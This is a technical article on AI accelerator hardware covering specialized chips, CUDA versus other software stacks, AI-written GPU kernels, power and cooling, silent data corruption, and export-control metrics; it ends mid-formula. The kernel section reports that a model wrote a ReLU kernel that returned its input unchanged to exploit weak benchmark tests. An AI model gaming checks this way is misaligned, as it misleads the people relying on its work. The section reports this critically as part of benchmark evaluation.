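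Google has adapted its chips to models fairly cautiously. It sized the TPU 8i's SRAM for reasoning models' KV caches and, as Vahdat explains, set the bandwidth of its data center network to suit trillion-parameter training. If Google has misjudged what models will need, these chips will be less efficient but will still run other models.

The start-up Etched took a much bigger risk in 2024 when it announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. It wrote that if another architecture replaced them, "our chips will be useless". Etched estimated that a multiply-add circuit takes 10,000 transistors and that the H100's tensor cores contain about 270,000 such circuits. That comes to 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. Etched concluded that a transformer-only chip could fit far more arithmetic circuits. The estimate overstates how much space could be freed for them,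 because some of the other transistors are in SRAM and in connections to memory and other chips, which a transformer chip also needs.

Etched said that eight Sohu chips could run Llama 70B at 500,000 tokens per second and replace 160 H100s. That total must include prompt tokens, which made up 94% of the test. At 140 billion operations per token, each chip would do about 8.8 PFLOP/s, 4.4 times the H100's 8-bit peak. The rest of the claimed 20-fold advantage depends on the H100s running far below their peak.

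Etched has since abandoned the transformer-only plan. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that it now makes inference chips for a variety of architectures. It delivered its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) puts its customer contracts at over $1 billion and attributes the chip's speed to low-voltage arithmetic and fast shared memory. The company's announcement on VCAOnline, *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation*, says its systems already run "non-transformer designs". Jane Street says in Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) that it is pleased with early results, but it also led the latest investment round.

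Taalas, a Canadian start-up, went further and built a single model's weights into the circuits. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). An H200's memory bandwidth would limit the same model, with 8-bit weights, to about 600 tokens per second. Users can change the context length and add small sets of extra weights, but running any other model requires a new chip. At the HC1's density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips.

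The HC1's model was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator. AMD nevertheless agreed in August to buy Taalas, and the deal was expected to close in the fourth quarter, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Hardwiring makes the most sense for small models that do one job for years.

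### Designing chips faster with AI

Specialized chips would be less risky if companies could design them faster. Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'* that OpenAI used AI to help design its Jalapeño accelerator and cut the usual development time in half.

Google's AlphaChip, an earlier and more disputed example, uses reinforcement learning to place blocks of memory on a chip, with rewards for short wires and little congestion. In 2021, Google researchers wrote in *Nature* that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later tried to reproduce the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software often did better. Google replied that the San Diego team had not trained the system on earlier chips first and had used too little computing power. Google has used AlphaChip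 on several generations of TPU, so its layouts are good enough for production, but this doesn't show that they are better than what other software would produce. Outsiders can't settle the question because the original tests used confidential TPU designs.

### Which changes would strand which chips

A change in model design can make a chip less efficient or unable to run new models. Xu and colleagues note that TPUs handle inputs of varying size badly, because the software has to pad them or recompile the program, and that more specialized chips have to send unsupported operations to another processor.

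| Kind of chip | Most damaging change in models | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Steps that can't run in parallel, or that differ for each piece of data | Most threads sit idle |
| TPU or Trainium | Small matrices, or shapes that change with each input | The arrays are partly empty |
| SRAM-based chip | Much larger models or KV caches | A system needs too many chips |
| Decode chip with HBM | Producing many tokens at once, as in text diffusion | Arithmetic becomes the limit and extra bandwidth is wasted |
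| Transformer-only chip | A replacement for ordinary attention | New models don't run |
| Hardwired chip | Any new model | The owner has to buy a new chip |

Attention is already changing. Most of Kimi K3's layers use the form that keeps a fixed-size summary, and a chip with circuits only for ordinary attention could not run them. GPUs, TPUs and Cerebras's wafers can run them because the new layers still consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

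## What programmability costs and what software is worth

A GPU can run a new kind of attention because it takes its instructions from software. Each instruction uses energy, since the chip has to fetch it, decode it and collect its inputs before doing any arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, says one CPU instruction takes about 250 picojoules, while adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules. He also describes a circuit for comparing gene sequences that uses 26,000 times less energy than a CPU doing the same step. Ratios like these are the basis for the claim that specialized chips must eventually beat programmable ones.

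### The energy of an instruction

Dally estimates that each GPU instruction has an overhead of about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. This estimate is for an old 45-nanometre process, but the ratio of overhead to arithmetic energy matters more than the absolute values. Nvidia lowers that ratio by making each instruction do more arithmetic.

| GPU instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Overhead as a share of the total |
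|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication on a tensor core | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication on a tensor core | 160 | 30 | 16% |

A chip with no instruction overhead could therefore do only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much matrix arithmetic per joule as a tensor core. Dally attributes a factor of 12.5 in Nvidia's 1,000-fold gain over ten years to such complex instructions and a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing.

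This answers the objection about instructions, but specialized chips can also save energy by moving less data. According to Dally, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small nearby SRAM, 50 from a large SRAM on the same chip and 640 from DRAM. In one of Google's tests, Nvidia's A100 used 1.9 times as much power as TPU v4. Instruction overhead alone could not account for that gap, so less data movement probably helps explain it.

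### From PyTorch to the chip

Most developers write their programs in PyTorch or JAX, two Python frameworks, and other software translates them into instructions for the accelerator. A common sequence in these programs is a matrix multiplication followed by an activation function, a simple formula applied to each output separately.

On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch normally runs the two steps one at a time. It passes the multiplication to cuBLAS, a library in Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. cuBLAS contains many prewritten kernels and picks one to suit the shape and precision of the matrices. The tensor cores compute the result, the GPU writes it to HBM, and a second kernel reads it back and applies the activation function.

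PyTorch can also record both steps and compile them together, often through Triton, a Python-based language for kernels. A Triton program describes the work on one tile, and the compiler divides that work among the GPU's threads. A programmer who needs more control can write the kernel in CUDA C++ instead.

JAX uses XLA, a compiler that receives the whole calculation as a graph before anything runs. On a TPU, XLA chooses the tiles, schedules their copies from HBM to SRAM and sends the systolic array's results to the vector unit for the activation function. Programmers can replace parts of XLA's output with kernels written in a language called Pallas.

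AMD's ROCm follows CUDA's structure closely. PyTorch calls AMD's own matrix library in place of cuBLAS, and many CUDA programs are easy to convert to HIP, AMD's CUDA-like language. Triton also works on AMD GPUs. But converted kernels often need retuning because the MI300 series runs threads in groups of 64 instead of 32.

Amazon's Neuron is closer to XLA. Its compiler takes a graph from PyTorch or JAX and assigns the multiplication to Trainium's systolic array and the activation function to a separate unit. Amazon also offers a language for writing kernels by hand, in which the programmer places tiles in SRAM directly.

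The main difference for programmers is how many decisions they make themselves:

| Decision | CUDA C++ | Triton | XLA on a TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the tiles | Programmer | Programmer, often by testing several | Compiler |
| Work of each thread | Programmer | Compiler | None, since each core runs one thread |
| When to copy data into SRAM | Programmer | Compiler | Compiler |
| Which steps to combine in one kernel | Programmer | Programmer | Compiler |
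| Order of machine instructions | Compiler | Compiler | Compiler |

### Kernel fusion

Combining several steps in one kernel is called kernel fusion. Suppose an H200 multiplies 4,096 tokens by a weight matrix with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs. At 16 bits, the result takes up 235 MB. Without fusion, a separate activation kernel reads those 235 MB from HBM and writes another 235 MB, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A fused kernel applies the activation function while the numbers are still on the chip and avoids both transfers.

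The multiplication takes at least 1.9 milliseconds, so fusion saves only about 5% here. Fusion helps much more when there is little arithmetic. Three simple steps run separately read and write the data three times, while a fused kernel does so once and can be up to three times as fast. In single-user decode, the data is tiny, so fusion saves time mainly by starting fewer kernels.

### The case that CUDA keeps buyers on Nvidia

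Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006, and many engineers have learned to program accelerators with it. Its libraries have been tuned over years for particular chips and matrix shapes. Debugging is easier when PyTorch runs one step at a time, because a developer can inspect each result, whereas a graph compiler may have merged the faulty step with several others.

New models tend to run on Nvidia's chips first. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models, focus on supporting Nvidia's chips on the day a model is released, and that their support for AMD's is passable. A company that wants to adopt each new open model immediately could lose weeks if it uses another chip.

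Breadth of support also shows up in benchmarks. According to NVIDIA (2026), only its platform had results on all seven tests in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training. Google did not enter Ironwood in the April inference round (Kim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). Staying out of a benchmark is weak evidence about software, however, since a company may have other priorities.

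### The case that CUDA no longer does

The largest buyers can afford to write their own software. For example, a hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. If each custom chip saves $20,000 compared with a GPU, 5,000 chips would cover one year of that cost. A company with 500 chips would lose money, so CUDA's advantage depends heavily on the size of the buyer.

Leading models already run without CUDA. Peake notes that Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium. These examples show that the software problem can be solved, but both companies have unusually skilled engineers and close access to the chips' designers.

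Google is trying to make the switch easier for everyone else. Its earlier software for serving PyTorch models on TPUs, TorchAX, went through JAX. The replacement, TorchTPU, connects PyTorch to the TPU directly. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports independent tests of the new software on long tasks for AI agents. On the open model GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, Google's Ironwood TPU produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were still ahead at 4 bits, which reduces the model's quality somewhat.

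On another model, Qwen3.5, Ironwood at 8 bits beat Nvidia's GB300 racks even when the racks ran at 4 bits. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia responded by assigning engineers and large groups of AI agents to improve its software. Nvidia's first new result was still 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the range, but Shan and colleagues expect further tuning to give Nvidia a slight lead at 4 bits. All of these results include the price of the chips, so they show that outside customers can now use TPUs economically, but not that the TPU is faster hardware.

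### Kernels written by AI models

If AI models can write good kernels for any chip, CUDA's libraries and trained engineers become less valuable. Most tests of this ability use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 programming problems that compares a model's kernels with PyTorch.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels written by seven leading models on Nvidia H200s. Under the usual rules, kernels written by the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. But those rules use PyTorch's full 32-bit mode as the baseline, which doesn't use the tensor cores for matrix multiplication. With the 19-bit tensor-core mode switched on and stricter tests for correctness, the average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

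The stricter tests also caught cheating. ReLU, an activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, but the usual test inputs contain no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speed-up on those inputs.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6, on 56 single-operation problems. The model wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them. Twenty-two kernels were faster than the best PyTorch version, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times.

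They then measured how much such kernels could speed up a whole model. If step i takes a share s_i of the running time and becomes σ_i times as fast, the time saved is

Σ s_i (1 − 1/σ_i)

In a 70-billion-parameter language model, Nvidia's matrix library and FlashAttention took up 86% of the time, and only 8.9% went to steps that a new kernel could plausibly improve. Making all of those steps 1.235 times as fast would cut the total time by 1.7%. In a recommendation model, such steps took up 58.2% of the time, and Agarwal and colleagues project a saving of 8.6%.

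This result supports both sides of the argument about CUDA. AI-written kernels add little on Nvidia's chips because people have already optimized the important kernels. A new accelerator has no library of optimized kernels, so almost all of the running time is open to improvement, and a model that could write a fast matrix multiplication for it would be far more useful. The tests above don't measure that ability, since they all ran on Nvidia GPUs.

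Porting may be getting easier. *FastKernels* (2026) cites KernelEvolve, a system in which Meta uses AI agents to write kernels for several kinds of accelerator. Higher-level languages help AI models write kernels, as they help human programmers. One small open model got no CUDA kernels right on its first attempts but 10.7% of those in Triton, a higher-level language, mainly because CUDA programs need more setup code.

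Agents that test and revise their work do better than models that answer once. *CuTeGen* (2026) describes an agent whose kernels averaged 1.71 times PyTorch's speed on single-operation problems, compared with 0.89 for an earlier agent. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, report speedups of 1.12 to 29.68 times over baseline kernels in a contest on Nvidia's B200. The wide range suggests that some of the baselines were poorly tuned. Expert-guided agents beat fully automatic ones on every operation.

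Checking a candidate kernel takes far longer than writing it, according to *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because software has to compile each candidate, test it for errors and time it in many configurations. Newer models will probably write better kernels, but those kernels will still need reliable tests. Agarwal and colleagues found that on four of the 60 problems they first considered, a kernel that output only zeros would have passed KernelBench's check.

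### Achieved and peak performance

Chips often run far below their advertised peak. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, Nvidia's GB300 system generated 9,821 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on delay. At 74 billion operations per token, that is 727 TFLOP/s, about 5% of the GPU's dense 4-bit peak. The calculation leaves out attention and prompt tokens, so the true share is somewhat higher. Much of the gap comes from memory and link limits during decode, which better software can only partly overcome.

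Software still made a large difference on the same hardware. NVIDIA compared the GB300's results in that round with its first results six months earlier:

| Test | Tokens per second per GPU, first round | Six months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, requests arriving over time | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, all requests available at the start | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, requests arriving over time | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
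| Llama 3.1 405B, all requests available at the start | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

Nvidia attributes the gains to faster and fused kernels and to better balancing of attention work among GPUs. The gains were largest on the newer mixture-of-experts model, for which engineers had had less time to tune the software.

For comparison, moving from GB300 to Rubin made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU in the November round. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 GPUs took 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03. Rubin's peak dense speed is at least 2.6 times the B300's at both 8 and 4 bits. If most of the arithmetic used those precisions, Rubin reached a smaller share of its peak than the B300 did, which leaves room for later software to speed up training.

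TPUs did well in the same round on a new reinforcement-learning test. Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) reports that 640 Ironwood chips finished in 18.02 minutes. Nvidia's fastest time was 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs. Google therefore used about 11,500 chip-minutes and Nvidia 10,700, a difference of 8%, although Rubin has 1.7 times Ironwood's 16-bit speed and 2.6 times its memory bandwidth. Larger systems usually lose some efficiency, so a test with equal numbers of chips would probably favour Nvidia more.

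Badly matched settings can produce much larger differences. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin delivered over ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3. In these provisional results, each Rubin GPU produced about 1,294 tokens per second and each GB300 GPU about 46, a 28-fold difference. Rubin's arithmetic throughput and bandwidth are two to four times the GB300's. The GB300 system was serving 48 requests on 48 GPUs, while 32 Rubin GPUs served 1,024, so software and settings probably explain most of the gap.

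### Telling a hardware lead from a software lead

For two chips A and B running the same job, the ratio of their measured speeds is

R = (L_A / L_B) × (u_A / u_B)

where L is the roofline limit for that job and u is the share of the limit each chip reaches. The first factor reflects hardware. The second depends mostly on software, although a chip that is hard to program can also keep u low. To compare them fairly, a tester would have to use the same model, precision, number of chips and speed per user, and report prices separately.

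Repeating the test with newer software on the same chips would show how much of the second factor was temporary. In Dally's example from MLPerf Training, the H100's best result was 6.7 times as fast as the A100's first, but software improvements had meanwhile made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both figures apply to the same test, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as the A100 with the improved software.

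Timings for individual kernels would help most in telling software problems from hardware ones. If two chips both reached 90% of their limits in large matrix multiplications and memory reads, but one was much slower on a complete model, the likely causes would be missing fusion, poor scheduling or slow communication. Engineers could fix the first two without changing the chip. If a chip stayed far below its limit on a plain matrix multiplication after years of expert tuning, the more likely cause would be its design.

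## Power, cooling and silent computing errors

Software that brings a chip closer to its peak speed also makes it draw more power, and electricity now limits how many chips a data center can run. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Designers can save energy by lowering a chip's voltage, but this leaves less margin against arithmetic errors, some of which go undetected.

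### Where the energy goes

Every wire and transistor in a chip stores a little electric charge, and changing a bit means adding or draining that charge. The power of the whole chip is roughly

P = α × C × V² × f + V × I

where C is the total capacitance (how much charge the circuits store per volt), V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the average share of the capacitance that charges in each cycle. The second term is leakage, in which I is the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. Because the first term contains the square of the voltage, a 10% lower voltage saves 19% of the switching energy.

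Until the mid-2000s, voltage fell each time transistors shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Shrinking every dimension by 30% also cut capacitance and voltage by 30% and let the clock run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then used half the power in half the area, so the chip got no hotter. Voltage stopped falling at around 1 volt because transistors built for lower voltages leak much more current. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink doubles the power per square centimetre unless the designer limits the clock speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that GPU improvements have generally required more energy, unlike CPU improvements in the Dennard era. Nvidia's B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the top server CPUs of 2025.

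Moving data takes energy because wires have capacitance too, and longer wires have more. The DRAM figure given earlier, 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for 64 bits, comes from Mark Horowitz of Stanford and is for 45-nanometre-class chips. Newer memory uses much less energy. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivering 2,048 GB/s uses 40 W, which works out to 2.4 picojoules per bit, or about 156 for 64 bits.

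Arithmetic has also become more efficient, so fetching data still takes much more energy than computing with it. At its rated power and peak speed, a Rubin GPU uses about 1.2 picojoules for each 16-bit MAC, including all the chip's overheads. Fetching one 16-bit weight from HBM takes 39 picojoules. Using a weight for many users at once therefore saves energy as well as time, and so does storing it in fewer bits.

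### Hotter chips

The table divides each GPU's rated power by its peak dense speed.

| GPU | Power (W) | Picojoules per 16-bit operation | Picojoules per 8-bit floating-point operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 2.4 | – |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 1.3 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| B300 (2025) | 1,100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

From the V100 to Rubin, energy per 16-bit operation fell to about a quarter, but speed rose 32-fold, so power rose almost eightfold. The H100's 700 W over a die of 8.14 cm² is 86 W per square centimetre, though the die's actual figure is slightly lower because the 700 W includes the HBM. A 2 kW cooking ring 20 cm across produces about 6 W per square centimetre. If Rubin's two compute dies are both close to the reticle limit, the GPU produces about 134 W per square centimetre. Cerebras's WSE-3 draws 25 kW but spreads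 it over a whole wafer, so it produces 54 W per square centimetre.

With air cooling, fans blow air through metal fins attached to the chip. A cold plate is a metal block that sits on the chip and has water running through channels inside it. For the same rise in temperature, water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Carrying away 2,300 W with a 10°C rise takes 3.3 litres of water per minute, or about 11,400 litres of air per minute.

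Immersion cooling puts the whole server in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. In some systems the liquid boils on the chip's surface and condenses on a cold coil above. Immersion cools every component, including those a cold plate doesn't touch, but technicians have to lift servers out of the tank to repair them.

NVIDIA lists an inlet water temperature of 45°C for its Rubin racks. Outdoor air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so a site can usually cool the water with outdoor radiators instead of refrigeration. But warmer transistors leak more current, and chips that get too hot lower their clock speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, describes a 1–2% variation in training speed over the day, caused by midday heat.

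Operators can also cap a chip's power below its rating. If a cap lowers the clock by 10% and the voltage can fall by the same share, switching power drops to 0.9³, or 73%, of its original level. The same electricity supply could then feed 37% more chips, which together would do 23% more arithmetic. Real gains are smaller, because leakage falls less and circuits fail if the voltage drops too far, and the extra chips cost money. Caps slow decode the least, because memory bandwidth usually limits its speed.

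### Load swings during training

Chips that train one model all compute at the same time, then exchange their corrections to the weights, then compute again. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a power supply for AI racks, an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops to communicate. Across 16,000 H100s, that is a drop of 9 MW. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts training campuses at 300 MW to 10 GW and warns that their power swings speed up wear on the turbine shafts of power stations.

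Generators in different parts of a grid can oscillate against one another at certain natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of these frequencies can make the oscillations grow. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations at 5 to 30 Hz within each burst of computing. Both studies modeled the load because measurements from the newest sites are not public, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

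*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists software changes, power smoothing in the GPU and storage in the rack as possible remedies. Software can steady the load by running pointless calculations during the pauses, but this wastes electricity. EasyRider uses capacitors and inductors for the fastest changes and batteries for slower ones, so the load on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. The batteries can be small. If the GPUs in a Rubin rack dropped by 80%, or 132 kW, spreading the change evenly over 30 seconds would take only 0.55 kWh of storage. Larger batteries that serve a whole site may work less well. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type could offset only 40–60% of the fluctuations.

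### Energy per token and per training run

How an operator runs a chip can affect energy per token more than the choice of chip. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H200, the GPU produces 69 tokens per second for one user and nearly 1,800 in total for 52 users. If it draws its full 700 W in both cases, each token takes 10 joules with one user and 0.4 with 52.

Comparisons between designs are only fair when both chips do the same work under similar conditions. These are the closest available from the results in earlier sections:

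| Comparison | Work | Energy used by the first chip, relative to the second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and Google TPU v4 | Training BERT or ResNet | 2.2 times | Measured, but speed and power come from systems of different sizes |
| AMD MI355X and Nvidia B300 | Running Llama 2 70B | 1.2 to 1.4 times | Measured speed, rated power |
| Meta MTIA 2i and a GPU | Nine recommendation models | About the same on average | Meta's own tests |
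| Nvidia GB200 and Rubin racks | Running Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 10 times | Nvidia's claim |

Only the TPU result shows a clear energy advantage for a specialized chip, and it concerns small models and a GPU from 2020.

Peak ratings greatly understate the energy used by whole training runs. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. That is 15 picojoules per operation, six times the V100's rating. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the same run at nearly 300 GPU-years, which implies that the GPUs averaged about 26% of their peak speed. Low utilization therefore accounts for a factor of nearly 4, and host processors, networking and cooling probably account for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

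### How a chip gives a wrong answer without an alarm

Silent data corruption occurs when a fault in a chip produces a wrong result and no error signal. One cause is a slight defect in a wire or transistor, which factory tests can miss because it produces errors only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers. Another is aging. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at the Chinese company ByteDance, cites the manufacturer's explanation that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of arithmetic circuits.

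Thin voltage margins make both problems worse. Every signal has to arrive before the next clock tick, and transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage. If the voltage dips when thousands of circuits start work at once, a slightly slow signal arrives late and the chip stores the wrong bit. Particles from cosmic rays can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but such an error normally happens only once.

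Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect memory, typically by adding 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Arithmetic is harder to protect because it produces a new number that has no check bits yet. If a multiplier outputs 51 instead of 50, the memory computes check bits for 51 and does not detect the error. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, notes that ECC covers DRAM and SRAM but not arithmetic logic or the registers between processing stages.

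Memory protection sometimes fails as well. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found a single flipped bit in a GPU's HBM that triggered no ECC alarm, although ECC should correct single-bit errors.

### How often it happens

The first large-scale evidence of silent computing errors came from CPU fleets. In 2021, Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines computed wrong answers. The same year, Meta engineers described a core that computed the integer part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, causing software to treat files as empty and lose data. A 2026 tianpan.co blog post, *When the Hardware Lies*, puts the rate Meta found across more than a million CPUs at about one fault per thousand devices.

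The best evidence for GPUs comes from long training runs. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Hardware caused about 78% of them, and Meta attributed six to silent corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions in a later Meta job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 of them from silent corruption or other numerical errors. Lei and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance for corruption.

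| Training | GPU-hours (millions) | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 21 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Meta's later job | About 57 | 37 | 1.5 |
| ByteDance | 35 | 18 | 1.9 |

(The 57 million is an estimate from the job's rate of interruptions, assuming eight GPUs per server.) The three rates are fairly close, although they include only incidents that someone noticed. At one incident per 2 million GPU-hours, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 20 hours.

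A few faulty machines cause most of the incidents. Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven servers, and investigations took hours to days. ByteDance's 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second as engineers removed those GPUs. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) likewise traces sudden jumps in the loss to one faulty GPU.

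### What corruption does to a model

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. They trained identical models on a faulty server and a healthy one, using software that made every healthy server produce exactly the same bits, so any difference came from the fault. To measure the effect of a single training step, they copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one after each update so that errors could not build up.

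The error in one step was small, at most 5.1% of the size of the gradient even on the worst server. When the researchers let errors build up, the loss curves on all the faulty servers looked the same as on the healthy one, but the models' weights drifted steadily apart.

Fine-tuning a finished model was riskier. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been in a different order. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the resulting model scored 0% on a test where the healthy server's model scored 91%. Earlier jumps did less damage because later training repaired it. These tests exaggerate exposure to hardware errors because the whole model ran on faulty hardware, but they were also much shorter than a real training run.

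Simple checks miss most corruption. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a detailed model of an Nvidia GPU. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the values that training software usually checks for. About half were zeros, and most of the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Similarly, only three of the 18 incidents in the ByteDance results caused a visible failure.

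### Screening, checksums and replay

Operators run stress tests before a GPU enters service and between jobs, but many faults appear later. Of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked, 25% appeared in tests before deployment and 40% appeared after about a year. Whether a fault appears also depends on the exact operation and numbers. Standard hardware tools detected 30% of ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs, and a popular stress test detected 20%.

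Running every calculation twice would expose nearly all errors, but it doubles the computation, and a third run is needed to show which answer is right. Checksums need much less computation. To check the product C = AB, software adds up each row of C and compares the totals with A × (B × 1), where 1 is a column of ones. In the systolic array example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The rows of C add up to 41 and 93, and A × (B × 1) gives the same totals.

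- The rows of B add up to 11 and 15.
- Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
- The rows of C add up to 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93, so the check passes.

If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 8 corrects it. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the row check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic.

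Rounding makes this check less reliable in low-precision training. BF16 numbers near 50 are 0.25 apart, so a row of 4,096 such numbers typically has a total rounding error of about 5, which would hide an error of 3 in one of them. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable in their tests. Lei and colleagues solved the problem by summing the results inside the tensor core at 32 bits, before the chip rounds them to BF16. Checksums on the rounded numbers detected errors about as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. But summing before rounding requires changes to the matrix multiplication kernel, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that most training relies on manufacturers' closed libraries, which outsiders can't modify.

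Lei and colleagues also check for faults using calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, software often discards intermediate results in the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. On a healthy GPU the two versions match bit for bit, so comparing a short fingerprint of each reveals a fault. This method caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and the checksums and related warnings caught the other six. The whole system slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked just a sample of the matrix products. It missed at least one faulty GPU, where the error occurred in a part of the model that the system did not check.

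Zheng and colleagues use replay, which begins after engineers notice something odd. The software splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares fingerprints at the boundaries between groups of layers. This adds less than 4% to the running time and lets training resume on healthy machines within an hour. Replay requires every calculation to be exactly repeatable, including the order in which chips add up numbers, but ByteDance found that this requirement slowed normal training by less than 0.01%. The main weakness of replay is that most corruption gives engineers no reason to start one.

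Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the most protection to the most sensitive calculations. They flipped bits at different points in small models and found that, among errors in the forward pass, those in attention's queries and keys did the most lasting damage, though they barely changed the loss at first. Their software computes queries and keys twice and checks other values for unusual changes in size, which slows training by 1.65–6.76%. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for abnormal weight updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. They tested this method on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

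In their method, Xia and colleagues assume that an error will not occur twice in the same way. But all 18 of ByteDance's incidents came from permanently damaged GPUs, which could make the same mistake again when they repeat a calculation. These GPUs failed only some of the time, so repeating the work on the same GPU would still expose many errors, but using a different GPU is safer.

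## Which chip measurements export controls should use

Under US export rules, companies have needed a license since October 2022 to send the most capable AI chips to China. The rules identify those chips mainly by their peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to their speed on a real job. Nvidia responded to the early limits by making GPUs that stayed just within them, reducing the capabilities the rules measured and keeping most of the others. The government then changed the measurements.

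### Total processing performance and performance density

The main score is total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues write as

TPP = 2 × M × b

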